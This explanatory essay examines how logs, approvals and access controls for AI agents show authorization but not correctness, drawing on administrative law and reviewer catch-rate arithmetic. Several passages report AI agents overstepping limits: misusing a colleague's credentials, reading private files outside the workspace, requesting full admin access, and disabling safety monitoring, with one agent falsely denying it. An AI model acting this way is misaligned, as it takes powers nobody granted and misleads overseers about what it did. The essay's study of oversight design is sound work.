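# Procedural Authorization and Substantive Correctness in the Oversight of AI Agents

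## What authorization and correctness each mean

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands, making payments or deciding claims. Organizations that use AI agents usually limit what the agents may do, require a person to approve the riskier actions, and keep logs. These controls can establish that someone entitled to permit an action did permit it, but they do not by themselves establish that the action was right. The same gap exists in the oversight of government, where American courts have argued for decades over how far to examine the procedure a public body followed and how far to examine its judgment.

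Most current agents consist of a language model and the software around it. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) says this software handles planning, memory, using tools, observing results and deciding to stop. The tools turn the model's text into actions, such as transferring money or deleting a file.

An agent's principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts. The term comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the American Law Institute's definition, under which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, with the agreement of both.

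Authorization is permission for an action from someone entitled to give it. An agent may be technically able to delete a file without having permission to do so. Permission can cover one action or a whole class of future ones. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that uses both forms. Its coding agents may edit files inside the user's project directories without asking, but they need the user's approval for each write elsewhere in the home directory. These limits are exact, whereas much of an agent's authority comes from instructions in ordinary language, which Zhang and colleagues describe as inherently ambiguous.

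Some writers define authorization more strictly. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) requires, in addition to a signature, that the approver know the relevant uncertainties and have a real opportunity to refuse. These are sensible requirements for an approver, but they make authorization depend partly on the quality of the decision. The narrower definition keeps authorization separate from decision quality, and it is closer to what logs and access controls can test.

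Substantive correctness means that a decision was right on its merits, given the information available at the time. Some questions have one right answer, such as whether a company owes a sum of money. Others, such as how strictly to limit air pollution, have several defensible answers, and any of these counts as correct.

### The duplicate invoice

Suppose a company uses a purchasing agent to handle its bills. In March it pays a supplier $18,400 for desks. In April the supplier's new billing system sends the same invoice again under a different number. The agent matches the invoice to a genuine purchase order and asks the manager responsible for the budget to approve the payment. She may approve anything up to $25,000, and she approves this payment because the supplier is familiar and the amount fits the order. The agent pays, and the system logs the request, the approval and the transfer.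 The company has now paid twice for the same desks, even though everyone followed its rules.

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, observes that an authorized actor may still produce an action that should not proceed, such as a payment for which authority exists but the justification is incomplete. He attributes part of the problem to automated checks that add up favorable signals and let an action through once the total passes a threshold. A known supplier, a matching order and a normal amount can push a duplicate payment over the threshold even though it fails the one condition that matters, an outstanding debt. Lavi proves that no choice of weights fixes this unless failing that condition blocks the payment outright, and he proposes a list of conditions that must all hold. However, he leaves each field to decide what goes on the list. Much of the difficulty lies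 in that decision, because a company that has never thought about duplicates will not list them.

Authorization and correctness can each be present or absent, which gives four cases.

| | Right on the merits | Wrong on the merits |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorized** | The manager approves a genuine, unpaid invoice within her limit | The manager approves the duplicate within her limit |
| **Unauthorized** | The agent pays a genuine, unpaid invoice without the approval it needs | The agent pays the duplicate without the approval it needs |

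The first payment is unobjectionable, but we can learn little about the manager from it. Even if she approves every request without reading it, she will be right whenever the invoice is genuine.

The authorized duplicate is objectionable because of the loss it causes. Nobody exceeded their powers, so a review of permissions will find no fault, and anyone who later reads the complete file will have little reason to reopen the matter.

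When the agent pays a genuine bill without approval, the company loses control over the decision, even though it owed the money. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent instead archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. All of them turn out to be unimportant, but Emily had asked only for suggestions and kept the choice for herself. Acting without authorization can also make it unclear who is responsible. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested coding agents whose own login failed while a colleague's valid login was in a nearby file. The agents misused the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of trials, depending on the model. Even if the code were exactly what the user wanted, it would be attributed to someone who had no part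 in it.

Paying the duplicate without approval is both unauthorized and incorrect. A permission check would have stopped the payment because it lacked approval, whether or not it was a duplicate. Zhang and colleagues report a comparable failure in which a user asked an agent to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps.

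The same researchers counted how often each combination occurred in 6,864 runs, which covered 286 tasks, four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three software frameworks. They judged separately whether each run completed the task and whether it went outside the user's authorization. Agents completed the task in 6,327 runs and overstepped in 1,209 of those. In a further 1.5% of all runs, they overstepped without completing the task. From these counts, the completion rate was about 92% both for runs that stayed within authorization and for runs that went outside it. In these runs, whether an agent stayed within its authorization was therefore almost unrelated to whether it completed the task. However, completion is a weaker standard than correctness, and the researchers built every task so that an agent could finish it without overstepping, which real work does not guarantee.

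### Right decisions and good results

A single result is an unreliable guide to whether a decision was correct. If the company pays a deposit to a supplier with sound accounts, and a fire destroys the supplier's warehouse a week later, the company has lost money even though its decision was correct. If the supplier of the desks notices the second payment and returns it the next day, the approval was still wrong.

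We also need to specify whose information counts as "the information available at the time." The manager's screen did not show the March payment, but the company's ledger did. Whether she is to blame depends on what her screen showed, while whether the decision was correct depends on what the ledger showed. She therefore acted reasonably but made a wrong decision, and is blameless for it. If the March payment had gone through a subsidiary whose books nobody at the company could yet see, the second payment would count as bad luck rather than a wrong decision.

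### Agencies, courts and two kinds of review

An administrative agency is a government body to which a legislature has given a particular job, such as regulating pollution or paying disability benefits. Like an AI agent, it acts under delegated power and often knows more about its subject than the people who oversee it.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is the general law on how United States federal agencies act. According to *Administrative Procedure Act*, an outline from ACUS, the federal body that advises on such procedure, the Act is based on a distinction between rulemaking and adjudication. In rulemaking, an agency sets policy for the future. It normally has to publish a notice of the proposed rule, accept written comments, and issue the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. In adjudication, the agency settles the rights or liabilities of particular parties,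 including whether someone gets a license. Some adjudications require a hearing much like a trial. The Act prescribes virtually no procedure for the rest, which ACUS describes as by far the most prevalent form of government action. Approving a single invoice is most like these less formal adjudications.

People harmed by an agency's action can often ask a federal court to examine it, a process known as judicial review. Section 706 of the Act (United States Code, *Scope of review*, 2011) lists separate grounds for setting an action aside. These include exceeding statutory authority, failing to observe a procedure the law requires, and, on the merits, making a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion".

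The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) shows that courts review an agency's authority, its procedure and the merits of its decision differently. Judges decide questions of authority for themselves. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, they owe no deference to an agency's reading of the statute that gives it power. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Court struck down a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student loans because the statute did not permit it, and that conclusion did not depend on whether cancellation was good policy. Judges can also set aside a rule if the agency skipped a required comment period, but they may not add procedural steps of their own. Their review of the merits is narrow. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, holds that a court "is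 not to substitute its judgment for that of the agency".

Procedural review means checking whether the decision-maker followed the required steps, and substantive review means checking whether the decision was right. Hard-look review falls between the two. A court checks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and alternatives and explained its choice, but does not decide the matter again itself.

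Even when a challenge succeeds, the court seldom makes the decision itself. vLex's *Section 104 Judicial Remedies on Review* (2011) describes direct reversal as rare. The usual remedy is a remand, an order that sends the decision back to the agency to make or explain again. A court can also order an agency to issue an overdue regulation but cannot dictate what it contains, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)*. A court reviewing the invoice in this way would decide for itself whether the manager had the power to approve it. It would then check whether she had considered the payment history, and send the request back to her if she had not. It would not normally work out what the company owed.

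### Why overseers check steps

This restraint comes partly from respect for the body that holds the delegated power and partly from a lack of knowledge. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, traces the pattern to the railroad commissions of the nineteenth century. Legislatures create expert agencies because a subject is too technical for them, and the same difficulty then keeps generalist judges from assessing what the experts decide. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly admitted during a 1984 case on air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In Caputo's account, courts responded by replacing substantive review with "procedural proxies." A judge who cannot evaluate an atmospheric model can still check whether the agency published its data and answered its critics.

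Caputo proposes the same remedy for AI systems in an earlier paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025). Requirements to give reasons and consider the whole record can partly make up for an overseer's lack of understanding. His later history is more cautious about what courts gained from the railroad-era arrangement. They could ensure that agencies gave reasons, but not that the reasons were good. Procedural steps also accumulate. A recent revision of the US standard for fine particles in the air changed one number and took three years and 700,000 comments.

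The manager with the invoice probably understands invoices well, but she lacks time and information, because the agent has handled the documents and she sees only a summary. She can compare the amount with her limit in a second and get a definite answer. To find out whether the company still owes the money, she would have to search past payments. She is not foolish to rely on the quicker check. A required step can make a correct decision more likely if it forces someone to look at the relevant facts. Requiring the approver to open the supplier's payment history would do that here. A second signature from someone who sees the same summary would probably add much less.

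Software checks show this most clearly because their designers have to specify the inputs. The check in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) takes in the action an agent proposes, the agent's identity and limits, and a written policy. It returns a decision to allow, deny or escalate, along with a signed log entry. For the duplicate invoice, it can verify that the payment fits the policy, but it can detect that the company has already paid only if someone has written a rule about duplicates and supplied the payment history. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a similar system, explicitly excludes the quality of the agent's reasoning and the correctness of the policy from the scope of authorization. A log, a manager's signature, a statement of reasons and an audit each need to be examined in the same way, by asking what information goes in, what is verified, and what that shows about whether the decision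 was right.

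## What a record of who approved what can prove

To build a complete authorization record, a company has to identify the agent, trace its authority to a principal, set the limits of that authority, tie the approval to one exact action, and keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each step rules out a particular failure, such as an impostor acting as the agent or an approver later denying the approval, but the approved action can still be a mistake even if the company completes every step.

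### Building the record

A company first needs to tell its agent apart from its employees. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes it as common for people to share their own passwords or accounts with agents. The log then shows the employee's name whether the employee or the agent acted. Fixed access keys are little better, because anyone who obtains a copy can use it. It is safer to give the agent its own cryptographic key and require proof with each request that it holds the key. An outsider then can't pose as the agent without stealing the key.

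The record must also connect the agent to a principal. *AI Identity* (2026) explains how an on-behalf-of token does this. The agent sends its own credential and the user's token to an authorization server, which issues a new token naming the user and the agent separately. A payment system that receives this token can verify that the purchasing agent is acting and that it acts for the manager, without relying on the agent's own claim.

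*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that a well-identified agent can still misuse valid authority that is too broad. A grant therefore needs an expiry date and a scope, which may restrict the operations, amounts and purposes it covers. A service can then refuse any request that exceeds the grant. Fixed limits still leave gaps because, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, ordinary tokens don't reflect what the agent has already done. An agent might be allowed to read customer records and to email outsiders, although nobody meant it to do one right after the other. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the system in *Bounded Agents* keeps a history and a budget for each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions.

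An approver also needs to know that the action she approves is the one carried out. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment system from ChainIT, where all five authors are executives. The system relies on a hash, a short code computed from a document so that any material change to the document gives a different code. The hash covers the payee, destination account, amount and other details. The approval attaches to that hash, and a single-use credential authorizes only the matching payment. If someone changes the account number after the approval, the hash no longer matches and the payment should fail.

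The last step is to keep a log that cryptographically links each entry to the one before it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a public register built this way. Anyone who holds an earlier signed checkpoint of the register can detect a change to an old entry, even one made by the register's operator. Combined with signatures, such a log makes it hard for the manager to deny later that she approved a payment. But the log protects only the entries added to it, and Blycha and colleagues concede that outside tests cannot show whether a register publishes every record it holds.

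### The duplicate invoice with a perfect record

Suppose the company had taken all these steps before its supplier sent the $18,400 invoice a second time. The purchasing agent proves its identity, and its token names the manager. The amount is within her $25,000 limit, and the grant has not expired. Her approval covers the hash of this exact payment, the bank pays what she approved, and the log is intact. The company still pays twice, because the April invoice has a new number and therefore a different hash from the March one, so the system treats it as a new transaction.

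Payment protocols guard against one kind of double payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, uses signed permissions called mandates. An agent holding a mandate that the user signed in advance may not present another until it receives a receipt rejecting the last one. This rule is meant to stop an agent from making several purchases on one permission, so it doesn't address the manager's case, in which there were two permissions.

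A cap on total payments against each purchase order would have caught the duplicate, since the first payment had already used up the order, but only if someone had thought to set one. The log is more useful afterward because it records both payments, and anyone who compares them will see two transfers for one set of desks.

### Designs from standards bodies, payment networks and lawyers

Standards bodies are still at an early stage. In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, requested comments on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to bind its identity to a human's, and how to make its logs tamper-proof. Their questions on authorization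 and auditing cover permission and proof, but not how to tell whether a permitted action was a good one. The center has since released a summary of the comments, but in November 2026 NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments".

Payment networks have more detailed designs. Under AP2, a user who is present sees and signs the final purchase, while one who will be absent signs a set of constraints. In the second case, the agent later signs a particular purchase with a key named in those constraints, and the merchant checks that the purchase matches its own signed offer and meets every constraint. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. Mastercard's open-source *Verifiable Intent* makes a similar distinction. According to its documentation, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*,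 the agent either forwards values the user has confirmed or chooses products itself within the user's constraints.

AP2's specification describes the constraints as a way to verify that a purchase matches the user's intent, but they verify only that it matches what the user wrote down. If the constraints specify running shoes under $100 but no size, the mandate is valid even if the user receives a pair that doesn't fit.

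Blycha and colleagues think that technical permission does not address who is legally responsible for the agent. Their November 2026 proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would register each agent to an identified legal person and attach contracts written in both ordinary language and code. A component called the legal interlock would compare each governed action with those contracts and then allow it, refuse it or send it to a person. The agent would also carry a signed credential that other companies could verify before dealing with it.

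AULA would settle some matters that an ordinary approval leaves open. If a manager approves an agent's request in Slack, the workplace chat service, it may be unclear whether she had the power to do so and whether the other party can rely on her approval. Messages can also expire or change while the software permission stays in force. An approval under AULA would form part of the contract. However, much of AULA remains a plan. The paper leaves the exact message formats for later work, lists empirical validation as an open question, and places the quality of a person's evaluation outside the architecture.

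### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent often splits a task among other agents, and each handover can spread authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of delegation, including full delegation, which lets the recipient act without constraints, conditional delegation, which applies only in stated circumstances, and depth-bounded delegation, which stops after a fixed number of handovers. Security engineers generally want permissions to shrink at each handover. AULA would enforce this through a "permission ceiling", under which a sub-agent's credential derives from its delegator's and can narrow the permissions but not add to them.

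*AI Identity* reports that when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way trace the authority back to the human. AP2's specification does not cover delegation between agents. *Bounded Agents* notes that recording a delegation chain does not narrow the authority passed along it, so even a complete and accurate log could show three agents in a row each holding the manager's full authority.

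The common law is stricter. An agent may not delegate its authority without the principal's express or implied permission, except for purely ministerial acts, which call for no judgment. Blycha and colleagues say the rule protects the principal's choice of whose judgment to rely on. As they describe it, the test in the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency is whether the agent was allowed to appoint a subagent, or at least appeared to be. The rule does not bind AI agents directly, because the law does not count them as agents. But Blycha and colleagues argue that its rationale may apply even more strongly to them, because software can create sub-agents faster than any principal could review them. Under AULA, the contract would state in advance whether an agent may delegate and how far, and an agent could not approve a request from a copy of itself that it had created.

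The permission ceiling limits what a sub-agent can do, while the legal rule protects the principal's choice of whose judgment to rely on. Suppose the purchasing agent passes invoice matching to a cheaper model that is worse at spotting duplicates. The cheaper model can spend no more than the original agent could, so the delegation stays within the ceiling, but the company chose the original agent for its judgment and is now relying on another model's. The legal rule separates ministerial tasks, such as sending an approved payment to the bank, from tasks that require judgment, such as deciding whether the company owes the money. A delegation record would be more useful if it showed which kind of task the sub-agent did, as well as how much it could spend.

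### Where the record and the action come apart

The approver may see something other than what the agent does. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of two people who approve a batch of payments on a screen that does not match the file later sent to the bank. A hash prevents this if the screen and the payment come from the same document. Under AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the screen that displays the mandate to the user must also run on deterministic code, because the shopping agent drafts the mandate and a language model could otherwise reword it on display.

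An approval screen can be accurate and still leave out information the approver needs. The manager's screen showed the correct supplier and amount but omitted the March payment. A short description can also cover a much larger action than it suggests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that someone inside the company asked an agent for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check stopped it. If a person had approved a one-line request for "billing access", the record would have looked completely normal.

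Standing grants, which give permission once for a class of future actions, separate the approval from the action even further. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule letting it run certain shell commands without asking. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43% allowed every command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The wording suggests that all three figures are shares of active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule permitted almost anything.

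Anthropic published these figures while replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasize the old system's weakness. Still, Claude Code can prompt a developer for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues explain why neither of the two usual ways to ask permission fits agents well. Asking at installation assumes that people know in advance what a program will need, and asking at each step interrupts them constantly. In the researchers' study, 205 people set data permissions for an imagined assistant and commonly allowed too much or too little.

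Wu and colleagues propose a model that predicted each user's choices with 85.1% accuracy. This would reduce the interruptions, but a predicted approval is not permission that anyone gave, and about one prediction in seven was wrong. In AULA, by contrast, the learning component could use a person's past decisions to refuse an action or ask for further approval, but could not widen the agent's authority by itself.

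Ordinary instructions cause a different problem, because an agent can read more into them than the user meant. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported two such cases, which OpenAI described in October 2026 and which involved its own agents. One agent, working on a repair, turned off automatic alerts to the security team, relying on an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search of chat history. Another was moving a program to a new system and removed its safety monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. OpenAI suggested the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

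In each case, a record would contain a real instruction to an identified agent. Nobody had given permission to weaken the monitoring, but a reviewer could establish that only by reading the instruction and deciding what it covered. The record therefore leaves it unclear whether the action was authorized, let alone whether it was right. Requiring separate, explicit approval for any change to monitoring would remove much of the ambiguity. The false denial is also a reason to have something other than the agent write the log.

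### Attribution, revocation and deterrence

Approval records let an organization find out who approved an action and withdraw an agent's authority, and they give approvers a reason to take care. Without them, an organization would struggle to correct its mistakes. A defender of these records could argue that this is their purpose, and that they were never meant to prove a decision right.

An approval record is best at showing who gave the approval. Blycha and colleagues note that even a reflexive approval is attributable if the system records it against a named person. NIST warns that habitual clicking undermines the accountability that human approval was meant to provide. Both can be true, because a signature can identify the manager without showing that she considered anything. A better record would also preserve what her screen displayed. AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence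 of what the user and the other parties saw. Similar evidence for the duplicate invoice would show that the payment history was missing from her screen. The company could then fix the screen, whether or not it held the manager responsible.

Revocation can take effect quickly and reach many credentials. Under AULA, withdrawing one agent's authority would invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. It would not recover money already paid, and a principal who has presented an agent as authorized can remain legally bound to a third party who deals with it in good faith and does not know that the authority has ended. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority, but he was still bound to a trader who did not know of the insanity. AULA would reduce this exposure by sending revocations to other companies' systems.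 A company that has not received the notice could rely on the old credential until it expires, which is a strong reason to keep expiry periods short. Revocation does not help with the duplicate invoice until someone notices it, because the company has no reason to revoke anything before then.

Deterrence also depends on whether approvers expect someone to find their errors. A manager who knows that her name goes on every approval may read the requests more carefully, but she has little to fear from carelessness if nobody compares the log with the supplier's account.

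## How much an approval raises the odds that a decision is right

An approval is evidence that a decision is right only if the reviewer would have been less likely to approve a wrong one. The strength of this evidence depends on three quantities: the share of submissions that are bad before review (p), the share of bad submissions that the reviewer refuses (the catch rate, c), and the share of good submissions that she refuses (the false refusal rate, f).

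Since the reviewer approves 1−c of the bad submissions, those that get through make up p(1−c) of the total. Good submissions that get through make up (1−p)(1−f). The chance that an approved action is bad is therefore:

p(1−c) / [p(1−c) + (1−p)(1−f)]

Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are bad. Anthropic planted a dangerous command in each of 1,053 coding sessions and found that people caught 13.6% of them and its automated check caught 89%. We can use these figures as the catch rates. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all permission prompts, which we can use as the false refusal rate. This is close to the true false refusal rate only if nearly all prompts are for good actions, and we assume that it also applies to the automated check.

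| | No review | Catch rate 13.6% | Catch rate 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions carried out | 100 | 86 | 11 |
| Good actions carried out | 9,900 | 9,603 | 9,603 |
| Share of approved actions that are bad | 1% | 0.89% | 0.11% |
| Odds that an approved action is right | 99 to 1 | 111 to 1 | 873 to 1 |

Approval by the weaker reviewer hardly changes the odds. If c equals f, approval doesn't change them at all, because the reviewer is as likely to refuse a good submission as a bad one. This is the extreme case of a rubber stamp, a reviewer whose approval hardly depends on whether the submission is good or bad.

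The quality of the submissions matters as much as the quality of the review. If the agent got one action in five wrong, 2.8% of the actions approved by the 89% check would still be bad. That is about three times the risk left by the weaker reviewer when only 1% of submissions are bad. The false refusal rate has little effect on the risk in approved actions, but it largely determines how much good work is held up. If 1% of 10,000 submissions are bad and the false refusal rate is 3%, even the better check refuses 297 good actions while stopping 89 bad ones.

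### Approval rates and catch rates

Organizations usually know their approval rate, the share of all submissions that a reviewer approves, because they can calculate it from the log. The catch rate is harder to measure because someone has to know which submissions were bad.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is a rubber stamp. Suppose 2% of submissions are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses exactly those and approves 98%. A reviewer who refuses 2% at random also approves 98%, but 2% of what she approves is bad. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code could reflect flawless review if 3% of the prompts were bad. The very high approval rates of courts that issue surveillance warrants are ambiguous in the same way.

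An approval rate is more useful alongside a separate estimate of p. If 10% of submissions are bad and the reviewer approves 98%, she can't be catching more than a fifth of the bad ones, even if she never refuses a good one. Changes in the rate over time can also help distinguish a competent reviewer from one who refuses at random, because only the competent reviewer's rate should fall when a batch of unusually poor work arrives.

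A seeded test measures the catch rate by placing known bad items among the real ones. A perfect reviewer refuses every planted item, while a reviewer who refuses 2% of items at random has a 1 in 125,000 chance of refusing three in a row. A few planted items are therefore enough to tell the two apart, but estimating a catch rate between these extremes precisely takes many more. The tester also needs to know the false refusal rate, because a reviewer who refuses everything will pass any test made up only of bad items.

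For the purchasing agent in the earlier example, the company could test the manager by resubmitting an invoice it has already paid, under a new number and with the transfer disabled. The company would learn much more about how well she catches duplicates than about whether she would notice a fake supplier, so the planted items need to resemble the errors that matter.

That choice can be contentious. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested the telephone help line of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by calling with tax questions and scoring the answers. In the first audit, about 87% were correct. The IRS disputed the design of later surveys, and the auditors conceded that nobody knew what a representative set of questions would be. In 1988 the IRS began making its own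 test calls, which the auditors soon found reliable. The IRS reported 90.4% accuracy in 2023. These calls show that a public body can run this kind of measurement for decades, although they tested answers rather than approvals.

### Adding a second reviewer

A common response to a weak reviewer is to add another and require both to approve. If each misses 86.4% of bad items and their errors are independent, both miss about 75% (0.864 × 0.864). If they miss the same items, adding the second reviewer catches no more of them, and 86.4% still get through. Even in the independent case, the risk in the earlier example falls only from 0.89% to 0.80%. If the reviewers' false refusals are also independent, the share of good actions refused nearly doubles, to 5.9%.

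Most real cases lie between these extremes. If two reviewers each miss a share m of bad items, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is m² + ρm(1−m). A given correlation raises this share by a larger factor when the reviewers are good. Two reviewers who each miss 11% of bad items would both miss about 1.2% if their misses were independent, but about 6.7% if the correlation were 0.56.

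*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured that correlation among three leading AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each model chose the better of two responses, and its choices matched trusted answers 91% to 93% of the time. But the models made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for item difficulty hardly changed the result, and the researchers could not identify the cause.

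A panel can therefore provide much less independent evidence than its size suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / [1 + (n−1)ρ] independent judges. Hossain and colleagues put this number at 3.5 for a panel of ten judges built from five smaller models. *SynthAVE* (2026) put it at about 2.6 for 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked product labels for online shops. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that it was about 2.2 for nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. These cases matter most for an approval process because requiring every reviewer to agree would not have stopped them.

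Some of Kohli's shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions. He took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, but he estimates that difficulty explains only a small part of the panel's shortfall. The number of effective judges also isn't enough to determine whether a panel is worth having. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, whereas Kohli's did no better than its best member, within the margin of error, and did worse on two of his three datasets.

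Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three of Google's. *SynthAVE* found more benefit from switching families, with a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In the Hossain experiment, leading models shared far fewer errors with smaller models, but the smaller models were also much less accurate. Adding five of them to the six leading models raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% that the three best models achieved by themselves.

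A second reviewer needs to be competent and to make different errors from the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the errors people made were fairly independent of the automated check's, but people caught too little to add much. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and people caught six of those, leaving 110. Even if the errors had been fully independent, about 100 would have remained. For the duplicate invoice, a clerk who works from the ledger would be a better second reviewer than another manager looking at the same screen, even if she were no more careful.

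### How expected review changes what people submit

So far p has been fixed, but people may submit better work when they expect someone to check it. Suppose 10% of submissions would be bad without review, but only 1% are bad when people expect a reviewer who catches half of the bad ones. If she never refuses a good submission, she approves 99.5% of all submissions and looks almost idle, but the share of bad actions carried out falls from 10% to about 0.5%. Nearly all of that drop comes from people submitting better work.

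Deterrence of this kind requires the reviewer to treat good and bad work differently. Cutting a corner raises the chance of refusal by c−f. A submitter who gains g from cutting the corner and loses r when refused has a reason to take care only if (c−f)r is greater than g. Judge Richard Posner made the same point in *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997), writing that "if parking fines are assessed randomly, you might as well park illegally". A rubber stamp can still deter people who don't know it is one, but probably not for long.

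This argument about incentives doesn't establish how large the effect is. In *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee*, Posner (1982) stated that the threat of towing deters illegal parking, "as every driver knows", but offered no measurements. The argument also applies less clearly to an AI agent. An agent that remembers nothing between sessions can't learn to be careful from past refusals, so the effect would have to come through its training, its instructions or the people who maintain it.

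To find out whether expecting review improves people's work, an organization has to examine submissions before the reviewer filters them. It could randomly assign some teams to a period without review, tell them so, and have someone independent check the work of every team. If the teams that expect review submit fewer bad items, the prospect of review is improving their work. The organization has to tell the teams when it suspends review, because otherwise they would keep preparing for it and the comparison would measure only what the reviewer normally catches. Where suspending review is too risky, introducing it one department at a time would give weaker but still useful evidence. A high approval rate is not evidence of deterrence, because a reviewer who approves everything also produces one.

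### When review is worth its cost

Let L be the loss when a bad action goes ahead, k the cost of reviewing one submission, and D the cost of refusing a good one. Leaving deterrence aside, review is worth its cost when:

p × c × L > k + (1−p) × f × D

Suppose again that 1% of payments are bad and the reviewer refuses 3% of good ones. Each review takes $5 of her time, and each false refusal costs $50 in delay, so review costs an average of about $6.50 per payment. If she catches 13.6% of bad payments, review is worth that cost for payments above roughly $4,800. If she catches 89%, it is worth it above roughly $730. For an $18,400 invoice, even the weaker reviewer prevents an average of $25 in losses. Review can therefore be worth paying for even when an approval barely raises the odds that a particular payment is good.

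Estimates of an additional reviewer's value should count only the errors that the other checks would miss and she would catch. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught a further 0.6% of the dangerous commands after the automated check. At that rate, adding a person to the automated check would save about $1 per $18,400 payment but cost $5 of her time.

American courts use a similar comparison to decide how much procedure the government owes someone before taking away a benefit. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports and a questionnaire that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his federal disability payments stopped. He argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled him to a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the majority that courts should consider three factors:

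- the private interest that the government's action will affect
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

These correspond roughly to L, to p × c for the additional safeguard, and to the costs on the right-hand side. A claimant who eventually wins receives back pay, so the interest at stake was income during the wait for a final decision. Powell thought the hardship was likely to be smaller than in an earlier welfare case, because disability benefits don't depend on financial need and a disabled worker may have private resources or other government aid. He expected a hearing to prevent few errors because most cases depend on written medical reports. He judged the risk of error over "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and a catch rate is also measured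 over cases in general. On cost, he noted that money spent protecting undeserving claimants may reduce what is available for deserving ones.

The parties in *Mathews* disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Later reviewers had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that claimants appealed after a first reconsideration. As a share of all decisions to deny benefits, the reversal rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% without the reversals at reconsideration. Claimants could submit new evidence at each stage, so a reversal didn't necessarily mean the original decision was wrong on the information then available. Powell treated the figures as relevant but not controlling.

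In *Van Harken*, Posner applied the test with numbers. Drivers wanted the officer who wrote a parking ticket to attend the hearing. Posner supposed that 5% of decisions against drivers were wrong and that the officer's presence would halve this. With an average fine of $55, the benefit would be $1.38 per case. He also supposed that officers would attend 67,000 hearings a year and lose two hours at each. The city would therefore use the working time of 67 full-time officers to prevent about $92,000 in mistaken fines a year. Posner called the calculations "inexact, to say the least", but changing his guesses even severalfold would not have altered the result.

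Few cases are so one-sided, and the test needs information that courts seldom have. Ho and colleagues argue that an agency that adopts an AI system without measuring its error rate makes a meaningful comparison impossible. They cite Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, which accused nearly 40,000 people and was wrong about 93% of them. The interest at stake is also hard to value, because back pay doesn't fully make up for the harm done while benefits are stopped. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Mathews*, pointed out that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and had to sleep in one bed.

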